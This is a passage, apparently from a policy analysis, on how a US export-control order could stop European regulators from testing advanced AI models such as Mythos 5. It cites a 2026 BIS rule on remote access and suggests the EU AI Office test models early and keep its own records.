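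The same power could obstruct testing. European evaluators were foreign nationals too, so Anthropic could not have given them access to Mythos 5 without American permission while the June order was in force. Under a similar order, a developer might have to choose between breaking American export law and risking a European fine for refusing access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a November 2026 rule that covers remote access to advanced chips and servers but leaves open whether the US government will claim the same control over models. The AI Office can partly protect itself by testing new models early and keeping its own records of the results, since a later order could end its access within hours.
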